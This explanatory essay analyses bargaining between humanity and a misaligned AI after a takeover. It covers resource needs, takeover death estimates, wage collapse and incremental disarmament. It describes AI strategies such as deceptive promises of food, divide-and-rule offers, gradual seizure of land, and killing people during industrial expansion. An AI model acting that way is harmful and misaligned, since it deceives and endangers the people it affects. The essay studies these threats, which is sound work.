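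A survey of people's actual circumstances gives more mixed results. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) used monthly answers from 472 adults in Britain and France, who made hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and various certain sums. The study counted people as risk takers if they turned down a certain sum larger than €400, the gamble's average value, and as risk avoiders if they refused every gamble, even when the certain sum was only €100. Risk takers gave 6% of all responses and risk avoiders gave 17%. Among the 5% of responses reporting the greatest fear of destitution and of losing home or work, these figures rose to 12% and 24%.

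Both risk avoidance and risk taking became more common, but even the people closest to the edge were twice as likely to avoid risk as to seek it. The predicted pattern, in which risk taking falls as resources shrink and then rises below a threshold, appeared only when de Courson and colleagues used this subjective measure and fitted a model with a single turning point. It did not appear clearly when they compared household income with unavoidable costs. The study cannot establish that poverty causes the risk taking, and its participants were unlikely to starve.

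Some research has looked at people for whom hunger is closer. Among poor farmers in Madagascar, food insecurity was the best predictor of willingness to take hypothetical gambles. Another study found that in three of four groups of herders, the poorest households mostly kept small livestock, which were productive but risky, rather than drought-resistant camels.

A later test, *Living on the Edge* (Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those close to the threshold but still above it put safety first. People cheated, stole or took other risks only in rare cases of severe hardship, when they had no outside support at all. Many participants had relied on family, friends or institutions. Humanity as a whole might have nobody comparable to turn to in a dispute with an AI, so the rare cases may be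 the relevant ones. But there were few of them, and a person can decide alone to steal.

### Why people might submit anyway

Desperate people will take a risk that has some chance of success, but if the chance is small enough, even a brief delay before they starve can be worth more to them. Suppose that people value their remaining lives in proportion to length, and expect to live another 50 years if they win a war. With a 5% chance of winning, fighting is worth 2.5 years to them, so they would accept a settlement that kept them alive for longer than that. With a 0.1% chance, fighting is worth only 18 days, so a month's food would be enough to make them submit. The case for a desperate war is therefore strongest when the AI is likely but not certain to win.

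People might also accept because they misjudge the terms. In the running example, people who saw a 6% chance that a share of 0.06 would be enough to live on would prefer it to a 5% chance in war. An AI that wanted to avoid fighting would have a reason to promise more food later or exaggerate how far the present supply would stretch. People would discount such a promise, since the AI would make it whether or not it was true, but they would have to dismiss it almost completely before war became the better choice.

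Gradual losses could have a similar effect. If the human share fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in small steps, people could still live on it at every stage, and the desperation model predicts that they would grow more cautious as they approached the threshold. By the time the share fell below 0.10, they might have lost much of the means to fight, and hunger would weaken them further. The Lakota gave up the Black Hills after the US Congress made their food rations depend on it, and Carthage surrendered its weapons before it learned Rome's final demand.

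People might not start a war even if they would all prefer one to starving together. A single fighter hardly changes the outcome but bears the full risk, so each person has a reason to leave the fighting to others and look for food. An AI could encourage this with separate offers. Feeding a tenth of the population would take 0.01 of the resources, and the AI could choose the tenth whose skills the others would need in a war. If their departure cut the remaining humans' chance of winning from 5% to 1%, the most the AI would concede to those humans would fall from 0.06 to about 0.02. If the AI expected them not to fight no matter how little it offered, it would have no reason to concede anything to them.

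## How large a share do people need, and would an AI leave them that much?

In the running example, we assume that people need a tenth of the disputed resources to stay alive. The real figure depends on what is in dispute. People need a large part of the Earth's farmland, but under a billionth of the Sun's light and almost none of the resources an AI could eventually reach in space.

### What people need on Earth

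Dillon's estimate of living space uses the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, 8.2 billion people would take up 6.3 million square kilometres. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) puts the world's land area at about 130 million square kilometres without Antarctica. People would need just under 5% of that, or about 4% if Antarctica is included. Bangladesh's density is an average over the whole country, including fields, so homes alone would take less.

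Food takes far more land than living space does. According to FAO's *Land at the crossroads of global challenges*, farming covers nearly 4.8 billion hectares, or 37% of the world's land, and land supplies more than 95% of the world's food. Pasture covers 25% of the world's land and crops the other 12%. Some of those crops feed animals or become biofuel, so people might manage on the cropland alone if they ate much less meat. Cropland plus living space at Bangladesh's density comes to about 17% of the land, though this counts some fields twice. Dillon expects reducing the area farming needs to take many years. Farming also accounts for 72% of freshwater use, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*.

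The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or about 2,300 watts per person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting work on superintelligent AI, notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power every human body. That is about 4% of the present supply, but people also need energy for farms, water pumps and transport.

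If an AI and humanity were dividing only the Earth's land, and farming methods stayed as they are, m would be between 0.17 and about 0.4. The AI in the running example, which would concede at most 0.06, would fall far short. Better technology could lower m a lot. If factories could turn 1% of the sunlight they captured into food, they could feed everyone on about 0.05% of the light that reaches Earth. But somebody would have to build the factories before the AI took the farmland.

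### What people need from the Sun

An AI with enough industry could get its energy from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving people all the sunlight they now get would seem to hardly reduce the AI's supply.

| Total in dispute | What people would keep | Fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Land outside Antarctica | Living space at Bangladesh's density | Just under 5% |
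| Land outside Antarctica | Today's farmland | 37% |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | As much energy as people now use | About 0.01% |
| The Sun's whole output | All the sunlight reaching Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| Everything an AI could reach in space | Enough to stay alive | Probably well under one billionth |

In practice the AI would have to make some effort to leave Earth its sunlight. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, considers a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. If collectors moved aside whenever they were about to shade Earth, the AI would lose the use of 5 parts in 10 billion of the swarm. If it left a ring permanently empty instead, it would lose about 4 parts in 100,000. Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light. But the Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from its whole disc, so the gaps would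 have to be much wider. This raises the losses to roughly 14 parts in a million for the moving gap and 0.7% for the ring. An AI could avoid most of that loss by using mirrors to send Earth its light.

The AI would also have to maintain the gap, because collectors that failed or drifted would gradually close it. The swarm would give off its waste heat as infrared radiation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Earth would by default receive about as much of this as it does sunlight, so if it kept its sunlight, it would get roughly twice its present heat. The AI could direct the infrared elsewhere or shield the planet, using few extra resources. But an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to do any of this.

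### Why timing matters so much

An AI would still depend on the Earth in the first years of its expansion. Dillon expects the resources people hold to matter most to it then, because every early delay reduces what it can eventually reach. People's needs come to far more than 0.01% of today's resources, which Dillon uses as the baseline, but Barnett was thinking of a much richer world.

Both can be right at different times. If people need everything the world now produces, output has to grow 10,000-fold before their needs fall to 0.01% of it. At 1.7% a year, the Energy Institute's figure for growth in energy supply in 2025, this would take about 550 years. An AI economy that doubled every year would get there in a little over 13 years, and after 30 years human needs would be one billionth of output. People would first have to survive the early years, when feeding them still takes a large share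 of output.

Heat could become a problem during that period even if people kept their farms. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. Drescher calculates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Producing that much heat would take about 90 times today's energy use. By the same reasoning, ten doublings of today's use would warm the planet by nearly 8°C. The heat gives an AI its own reason to move industry into space, where it can get rid of heat more easily, but the AI could do a lot of damage before it does.

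A dispute over sunlight would probably come decades after the disputes over land, water and heat. Drescher's timeline comes from *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg design a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, and the work takes 31 years. Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years, and most of the loss comes in the final two or three.

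*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures all these early losses as a delay. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI expands at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, slows down while it moves people into them, then resumes. This pause accounts for the delay of under a month mentioned earlier, and Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely to last a year. Keeping the Earth habitable would probably take longer, though still under a year, and would reduce the AI's long-run resources by something like one billionth. After that, keeping people alive would take few resources. A patient AI would lose less by giving them a whole star a few decades later than it lost from the original delay.

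So Dillon's large share of the Earth and Greenblatt's billionth of the universe can describe the same concession. The AI might give up a third of the world's land for a month and lose almost nothing in the long run. Whether it would consider the loss that small depends partly on its patience. If it valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it 1% of the value, which is ten million times one billionth. Greenblatt adds that a very impatient AI would also gain less from taking over and would be more willing to make a deal.

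Rivals could make even a patient AI hurry. If two AIs each doubled their industry every month, and one stopped for a month to build shelters, its industry would end up half the size of the other's. In a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers this kind of race the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The AIs as a group would gain almost nothing from going a few days faster, but one of them could gain a much larger share by getting ahead of the others. If they all agreed to slow down, they could keep people alive without any of them falling behind.

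### Would an AI pay a tiny cost?

In his essay, Yudkowsky disputes the claim that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. Earth's share of the sunlight is equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because it is a tiny fraction of his wealth. He would have to want whatever the money was for. Even if he gave away $77 at random until he had nothing left, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts. There are many more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

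The argument also requires AIs that always want more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build them, because they train AI to persist with hard problems and would replace a system that was content with little. He compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. One commenter responded that AlphaGo, a Go program trained to win by any margin, often gives away points near the end of a game it is certain to win. An AI might likewise leave the Earth its sunlight if more energy would not help it. Yudkowsky doubts that all of a powerful AI's goals would be like this. If it had a hundred goals, it would want the whole Sun even if only one of them benefited from a little more energy.

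Several readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another noted that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Others defended Yudkowsky, replying that Arnault chooses causes that matter to him and that an AI would have countless other things to spend on. One commenter answered that people have a special position because they already exist, so an AI has to decide what happens to them, while it can ignore beings it has never created. All of this is little evidence of whether an AI would leave people a share, because Arnault's habits don't show what an AI would want.

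Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them even if it had plenty of other energy. It could both burn the world's plants and animals for fuel and collect the Sun's light. It might also worry that people would build a rival superintelligence, so it would have to guard them as well as feed them. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

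Christiano's main answer to Soares was that an AI would gain so little by killing people that even a slight preference for their survival or their deaths would decide the matter. Christiano put the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most of their members doubt exist. Christiano expects training to leave AIs with a jumble of preferences too, and sees many ways for them to care a little about the civilisation that made them. Christiano thinks the chance of this might be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

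Soares agrees that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But it might then replace actual people with something that suited its preferences better, which Soares counts as killing them. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about the people who exist is almost as hard as aligning it completely. This objection is more serious than the one about Arnault, because such an AI would be willing to give up some resources and people would still die.

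An AI might also care about actual people and still decide that keeping them alive would take too many resources. The earlier objection about peaches and apples made this point, and another reader of Greenblatt's essay illustrated it with numbers. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would then give up at most 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. A galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, so the AI would let everyone die if saving them meant giving up one galaxy.

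Greenblatt's estimates concern an AI that would give up a small fraction of its resources, however large the total. Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly have this attitude if it respected the wishes of beings that already exist. An AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ended up arranged would not have it, and Greenblatt accepts that such an AI would have no reason to keep people alive.

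Greenblatt put the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and tentatively attributed 60% of that to trade and 40% to the AI's own concern for people. The trade could be with aliens the AI later met, or with distant civilisations it would never meet but might still want to cooperate with. The reader who proposed the star example gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AI might pick up in training.

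### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates that about half of people would die after a takeover and that extinction is about 25% likely. These estimates combine three causes of death. The largest is industrial expansion, which Greenblatt expects to kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of extinction. The takeover itself might kill another 25% of people on average if expansion did not wipe everyone out, with a 5% chance of extinction. An AI could also want people dead or drastically altered, which adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, or copies their minds into a computer in a way they would object to on reflection.

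The figure for the takeover itself is especially uncertain. Greenblatt argues that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, and that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Commenters pointed out that people who seize power usually want a population to rule, and an AI might not. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need few of their citizens. Greenblatt also expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise.

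In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects either few people to die or nearly everyone. His estimates cover the arrival of superintelligence, whether or not it takes over.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo | 29% |

If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average. One reason is that people would fight back once they saw what was happening, and the AI would lose unless it removed the threat entirely. Another is that hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh tradeoffs as carefully as Greenblatt's scenario requires, because current AI systems often seem irrational when they defy people.

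Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate number. The comparison is weak because passengers all go through the same crash, while people live on several continents with different climates and food supplies. The argument about resistance is better, although an AI that had already disarmed people might not need to kill them all.

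These are personal judgements, which can change quickly. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, one person estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but later added that mass death now seemed notably less likely.

The estimates still affect which settlements people should accept. The earlier examples assumed that everyone would die if humans lost a war. If half would instead survive a defeat, in line with Greenblatt's average, and humans had a 5% chance of winning, each person would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving a war, ignoring deaths in a war that humans won. A human share of 0.03 of the disputed resources, which could feed 30% of people if m is 0.10, would then be worse than fighting. If 89% of people would die in a defeat, as Levin's average suggests, each person's chance of surviving a war would be only about 15%, and the same settlement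 would be better than fighting. Both averages are for takeovers in general, and an open war would probably kill more people than a takeover they had no chance to resist.

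## Can people hold property, trade in peace and still starve?

A settlement that gives people enough to live on at first can later leave them with too little, even if neither side breaks it. People who hold their share as money, company stock or the right to sell their labour still have to buy food, and what they can buy depends on prices. If an AI economy lowered wages or raised the price of land and energy, people could keep all their property and still go hungry.

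### Starvation in an efficient market

Textbook models of a competitive economy rule out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, everyone survives with trading too. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption because few people could live for long on what they produce alone. They proved that a large economy can still reach an equilibrium, where prices match supply to demand, and that some people may not survive in it. The outcome is also efficient in the economists' sense, because any change that saved the starving would leave someone else worse off.

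Their main example is a farming economy, described here with simple numbers. A hundred people live on 200 plots of land. Each season, a plot needs one month's work and yields one ration, which feeds one person for the season. Each person can work four months a season. Forty people own five plots each, and the other sixty own nothing.

If everyone lived, they would offer 400 months of work, but the land can use only 200. Workers would undercut each other until the wage reached zero, and the landless could buy no food. The market balances only once fifty people have died, leaving the forty owners and ten of the landless. The wage is then a quarter of a ration per month, so a landless worker earns exactly one ration in a season, and each plot rents for three-quarters of a ration. The harvest is 200 rations, twice what the original hundred people needed, and each owner eats 4.75 of them.

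Nobody in this economy steals, cheats or holds a monopoly. The fifty can't save themselves by trading only with each other, because they have no land.

Coles and Hammond discuss several remedies. If everyone received two plots, they could each grow two rations. A tax on rent would also work. With everyone alive and looking for work, the wage would be zero and the rent one ration per plot, so a 50% tax would raise 100 rations, one for each person. The owners would still have 3.5 rations each. The government could pay this out as money or buy the food and distribute it. Subsidising food prices would save nobody, because producers' prices would rise to absorb the subsidy and the taxes that paid for it would take back the gain. That result depends on the assumption that farming always needs land and labour in the same proportions. Coles and Hammond doubt that private charity would fill the gap,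 because each donor has a reason to leave the giving to others.

AIs could make things worse for the landless in this example just by offering to work. Suppose they could do a month's farm work for energy worth a tenth of a ration. A person could then earn at most 0.4 rations in a season, and rent would rise to 0.9 rations per plot. The ten landless workers who survived before would now die, and so would anyone who owned less than two-thirds of a plot.

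### Sen and the Bengal famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981) that famines often happen without a significant fall in food per head. He looked instead at whether people could get food by legal means, such as growing it, buying it or claiming it from the state, which he called entitlements. A labourer whose wages no longer buy enough rice has lost an entitlement, even if the shops are full. Sen applied the idea in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) to the Bengal famine of 1943 and to later famines in Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh.

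The Bengal famine killed over two million people, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 11% more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, according to Bowbrick's *Professor Sen's version*, which disputes the calculation. In Sen's account, the war economy raised some people's incomes, so they ate more and prices rose beyond what others could pay. Speculation and panic hoarding pushed prices up further. Subsidised food protected most residents of Calcutta, and many of those who died there were destitute people who had come from the countryside to look for food.

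Bowbrick argues that Bengal was short of rice. A cyclone had destroyed 30% of the crop, and a ban on trade between provinces made it harder to bring in more. Rice prices also rose much faster than those of fish, milk and haircuts, which a rice shortage explains more easily than general inflation does. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, quoted by the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2015), found little evidence of any famine without some fall in food supply, and suggested that modern scholars may underestimate the role of such falls.

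The critics have a good case against the claim that Bengal had plenty of food. But a shortage doesn't explain who goes hungry, and Sen's approach does. With AI, both explanations could apply. If AIs outbid farmers for land, harvests would shrink and food would become more expensive, and the people with the least to sell would starve first.

### Could AI push wages below subsistence?

Barnett argued in 2024 that AI and humans would probably compromise. In January 2025, Barnett argued that human wages could fall too low to live on, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

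In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. Barnett uses a standard formula in which output is A × L^a × K^b, where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of equipment and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The wage is then

a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b.

Since a is less than 1, wages fall as the number of workers rises. An AI that can do any job counts as another worker. If a is 0.6 and AIs multiply the workforce by 100 but the equipment stays the same, wages fall by 84%. Barnett thinks the workforce could outgrow the equipment because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project.

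But AIs could also build equipment and improve technology. If workers and equipment doubled together, and nothing else was scarce, the economy would be like two copies of the original, and wages would stay the same. So AI's ability to do every job is not enough to lower wages in the long run.

Barnett's long-run argument therefore relies on inputs that nobody can make more of, mainly land and energy. Suppose a fraction c of all income goes to landowners. If workers and equipment both multiply by k while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by k^(−c). In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell puts natural resources' share of income at around 5%. With c = 0.05, a thousandfold expansion would lower wages by 29%, which a 41% improvement in technology would offset. With c = 0.5, the same expansion would lower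 wages by 97%. Trammell expects the resource share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but presumably to reach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years but must eventually reach physical limits. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AIs competing for the same land and energy would push wages down.

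In an economy with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence eventually recover to that level, because workers starve and labour becomes scarcer. AIs remove this lower limit on wages, because they can keep working at any wage that covers their running costs. Barnett expects those costs to fall below the cost of feeding a person, partly because AIs don't get tired or lose concentration. Land that could grow a person's food might also be worth more as a site for computers.

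Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett stops short of higher odds because governments might protect human jobs, some customers might prefer human workers, and people might be slow to trust AIs with management. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live on investments, government support and charity. But in the Epoch AI article, Barnett calls government support and charity especially promising if AI is aligned. Under a settlement with a misaligned AI, people would depend much more on what they owned and on the terms they had agreed to.

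### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful about wages. His Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in the work that requires it to give up the least.

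Smith imagines that some computing power could produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and leave medicine to the human doctor. Smith argues that more computers don't remove the need for this choice, because a richer economy also has more valuable uses for them.

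This explains why people might have jobs, but it doesn't determine what the jobs pay. Suppose that in a day an AI can either produce 1,000 rations, each enough to feed one person for a day, or repair 10,000 tools. A person can grow 0.2 rations or repair five tools. The AI therefore gives up 0.1 rations for each tool it repairs, while the person gives up only 0.04. Both gain if the person repairs tools for the AI at any price between 0.04 and 0.1 rations per tool. At 0.09, the person earns 0.45 rations a day, which is more than twice what they could grow but still too little to keep them from starving.

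In this example, nobody will give more than 0.1 rations for a repair, because the AI could do the repair by producing 0.1 rations less food. The person can therefore never earn more than half a ration. Progress in AI can raise or lower this limit. If the AI became twice as good at producing food, a repair would be worth up to 0.2 rations and the person could earn a full ration. If it became twice as good at repairs instead, the most the person could earn would fall to a quarter of a ration.

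Even some defenders of human wages accept this point. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, a reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, and the post's author agreed. The post also relies on differences between people and the horses that engines replaced. People can use new technology, they are not perfect substitutes for AI, and as owners of AIs they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The last point does not apply to a settlement in which the AI itself is an owner. Smith's argument also assumes that humans own the AIs, and Smith lists losing that ownership as a separate worry.

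Smith makes an exception for energy. Comparative advantage protects workers when AI is limited by something people don't need, such as computing power. But people and AIs both need energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price until others couldn't afford fuel or food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their owners got rid of them when the land and labor used to keep them became more valuable in other uses. Smith also mentions cash crops, which are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s by sending local resources to richer buyers far away.

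Smith doubts that AI would go this far, because governments would probably intervene and chips are hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so something other than energy may limit the supply of computing power. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that chips can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the size of an atom, and that demand for computing power grows faster than its price falls. Computing power may well stay scarce for these reasons, but food could still become expensive, since data centres need land and electricity. Noahpinion's 2026 version presents the whole argument as a case for limiting the land and energy data centres can use.

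In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would settle if AI could do all work and computing power kept growing. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, or stay below it in jobs that people keep, and the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. Restrepo still finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Some of them could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market would have to pay them at least that much to stay.

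The zone would also need land and energy. If these are scarce, its members have to compete for them with the AI economy, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. But Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, total wages and rents would still rise, and people own the land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. They argue that the result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour, and that wealthy owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value of what they produce.

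Restrepo's point about rents does not help people who have already given most of the land to an AI. It also applies to people as a group, not to every person. In the farming example, higher rents benefited the forty owners but not the landless.

### Living on property instead of wages

People whose work earned almost nothing could still live well on income from assets. Trammell expects nearly all income to go to the owners of capital once machines can do every job. But about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42% held no stocks. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell expects to gain little from automation. A country could be rich on average and still contain many people with neither useful work nor property.

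Owning a fixed fraction of the whole economy would help, but it is hard to arrange. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that index funds do not track the full economy and that no fund lets people buy a piece of every start-up. According to Trammell, private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. To keep their fraction, people would also have to reinvest as large a share of their returns as other owners do. If AIs reinvested everything and doubled their assets every year, while people spent half their returns, people's fraction of the economy would fall by 94% in ten years.

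Their assets would still have grown more than fiftyfold in that time, so whether they could eat would depend on the prices of food and farmland. If total income is Y and landowners receive a fraction s of it, renting all the land costs s × Y. Someone with an income of I can therefore rent a fraction I/(sY) of the land. With present farming methods, people need about 17% of the world's land outside Antarctica for crops and living space. The table below compares three promises that would each provide 20% of the land today, assuming all land costs the same to rent.

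| What the settlement promises people | Land they can use today | Economy 100 times larger, land still receives 5% of income | Economy 100 times larger, land receives all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum, equal to 1% of today's total income | 20% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| A fixed fraction, 1% of total income each year | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| The use of 20% of the land | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The fixed sum fails in both futures, even though the AI pays it in full every year. The fixed fraction keeps up with growth but not with a rise in the share of income that goes to land. Since rent cannot exceed total income, people who receive a fixed fraction of income can always rent at least that fraction of the land. People who needed 17% of the land would therefore be safe with 17% of income, but with only 1% they would need farming methods that used far less land. The guarantee of land keeps them fed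 in every case but gives them no share of the economy's other growth. The fixed fraction, by contrast, would buy a hundred times as much of anything whose price hadn't risen.

Giving people money can work as well as giving them food if the amount follows the price of what they need. In Coles and Hammond's example, the rent tax gives each person enough to buy one ration at the current price. Indexing the payment to average prices would not be enough. If computers and manufactured goods became much cheaper while food became ten times more expensive, average prices could fall, which would reduce the payment.

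Taxes could undo a guarantee of land. People who hold 20% of the land and need 17% can rent out the other 3% to pay a tax of up to 15% of their land's rental value. A higher tax would take land they need for food. Trammell explains that governments may favour land taxes because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and owners can't move it abroad. The effect on people depends on who gets the money. A 50% tax fed everyone in the farming example because the government paid it out equally to all inhabitants. If the AIs kept the revenue, the same tax would leave people with 10% of the land. An equal payment to every taxpayer would hardly help either if AIs counted as taxpayers and outnumbered people by a thousand to one.

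A promise in kind must also cover everything the food depends on. Farmland is little use to people who can't afford water, fertiliser or electricity for their pumps, and an AI that sold them these things could raise the price without taking any land. The amount promised has to keep up with people's needs too. With present farming methods, 20% of the land would be too little once the population had grown by more than about 18%, even if the AI kept the agreement.

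## Does a peace protect people who have given up their arms or their food supply?

A guarantee of land or food lasts only while the AI has a reason to keep it. In the bargaining model, the AI keeps it because the people could fight, might win, and would inflict some losses on the AI. A settlement that requires them to hand over their weapons, or the farms and power stations they would need in a war, removes much of the AI's reason to honour it.

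Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 2% of the disputed resources by fighting. The AI would concede at most 1 − 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.12 of the resources to avoid war. People need 0.10 to live, so they accept 0.12 and agree to disarm. Disarming raises the AI's chance of winning to 99%.

| | Before people disarm | After people disarm |
|---|---|---|
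| AI's chance of winning | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| AI's fallback | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Humans' fallback | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Largest acceptable concession | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The AI holds 0.88 under the settlement but could now expect 0.97 from a war. It will therefore concede at most 0.03, enough for 30% of the people to live on.

People who foresaw this might refuse to disarm. Suppose the two sides divide the same resources twice, once before disarmament and once after, and the winner of a war takes everything both times. Fighting at the start is worth 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18 to the humans. Disarming is worth at most 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, so they would rather fight.

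The AI could try to make up the difference in advance. It expects a war to leave it with 1.78 of the 2 units of resources available over the two rounds, so it would give up as much as 0.22 to avoid one. It could hand over 0.20 in the first round, and people could save half for the second. But once they had disarmed, the AI could seize their savings. Giving people more in advance also stops working over longer periods. With fifteen rounds, even if people received everything in the first round and 0.03 in each later one, they would expect more from a war.

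If people kept their weapons, the AI's chance of winning would stay at 90% and it would still have reason to concede up to 0.12. It might insist on disarmament anyway because it feared that armed humans would attack first.

### Losing a little at a time

James Fearon returned to this problem a year after *Rationalist Explanations for War*. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. In each period, one state announces a new division and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous period, and the winner keeps all the territory permanently.

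Fearon found that the two states never fight if neither likes gambling, they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and the odds of winning change smoothly with how much territory each holds. The state making the demands can then always choose one just small enough for the other to accept.

Suppose an AI makes the demands, and each side's chance of winning equals the fraction of the land it holds. Both sides value each period 10% less than the one before, and a war would cost the humans half of what all the land yields in one period. Giving way lets them put off that cost for a period, which is worth 0.05 to them. Losing 0.005 of the land permanently costs them the same amount, so the AI can take another 0.005 in every period. In general, each slice is

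c_H × (1 − δ)²,

where c_H is the humans' cost of war, measured here against one period's yield, and δ is the weight both sides put on the next period compared with this one, 0.9 in the example. If the humans start with half of the land, they have none left after 100 periods, and there is never a war.

If land had no effect on the odds, the AI would take 0.05 once and then stop. When people know that land brings power, they resist large demands, so the AI takes only 0.005 at first. But the demands continue, and after ten periods people have lost the same 0.05.

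The long-run result depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. The table shows three cases in Fearon's model, which all use the costs above and start from an even division.

| Change in the chance of winning for each extra 1% of the land | What happens to the human share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | It falls towards 40% and stays there |
| 1 percentage point | It reaches zero after 100 periods |
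| 2 percentage points | It reaches zero after 36 periods |

In the first case, the side that gives up land loses strength slowly and soon becomes willing to fight for what remains. Scholars of international relations call this defence dominance. The last case is offence dominance, where each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Fearon shows that in this case, a side that starts out clearly weaker loses everything or nearly everything under almost any bargaining procedure. The outcome in the middle case depends more on who gets to make the demands.

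It is hard to say whether a conflict with an AI would favour offence or defence. If an AI could use extra land and energy to make more copies of itself, and turn those copies into military strength, offence would probably dominate. Weapons that let a small side do great damage favour defence, and Fearon notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have this effect among major powers. People who gave up such weapons could lose the advantage that had made their share stable.

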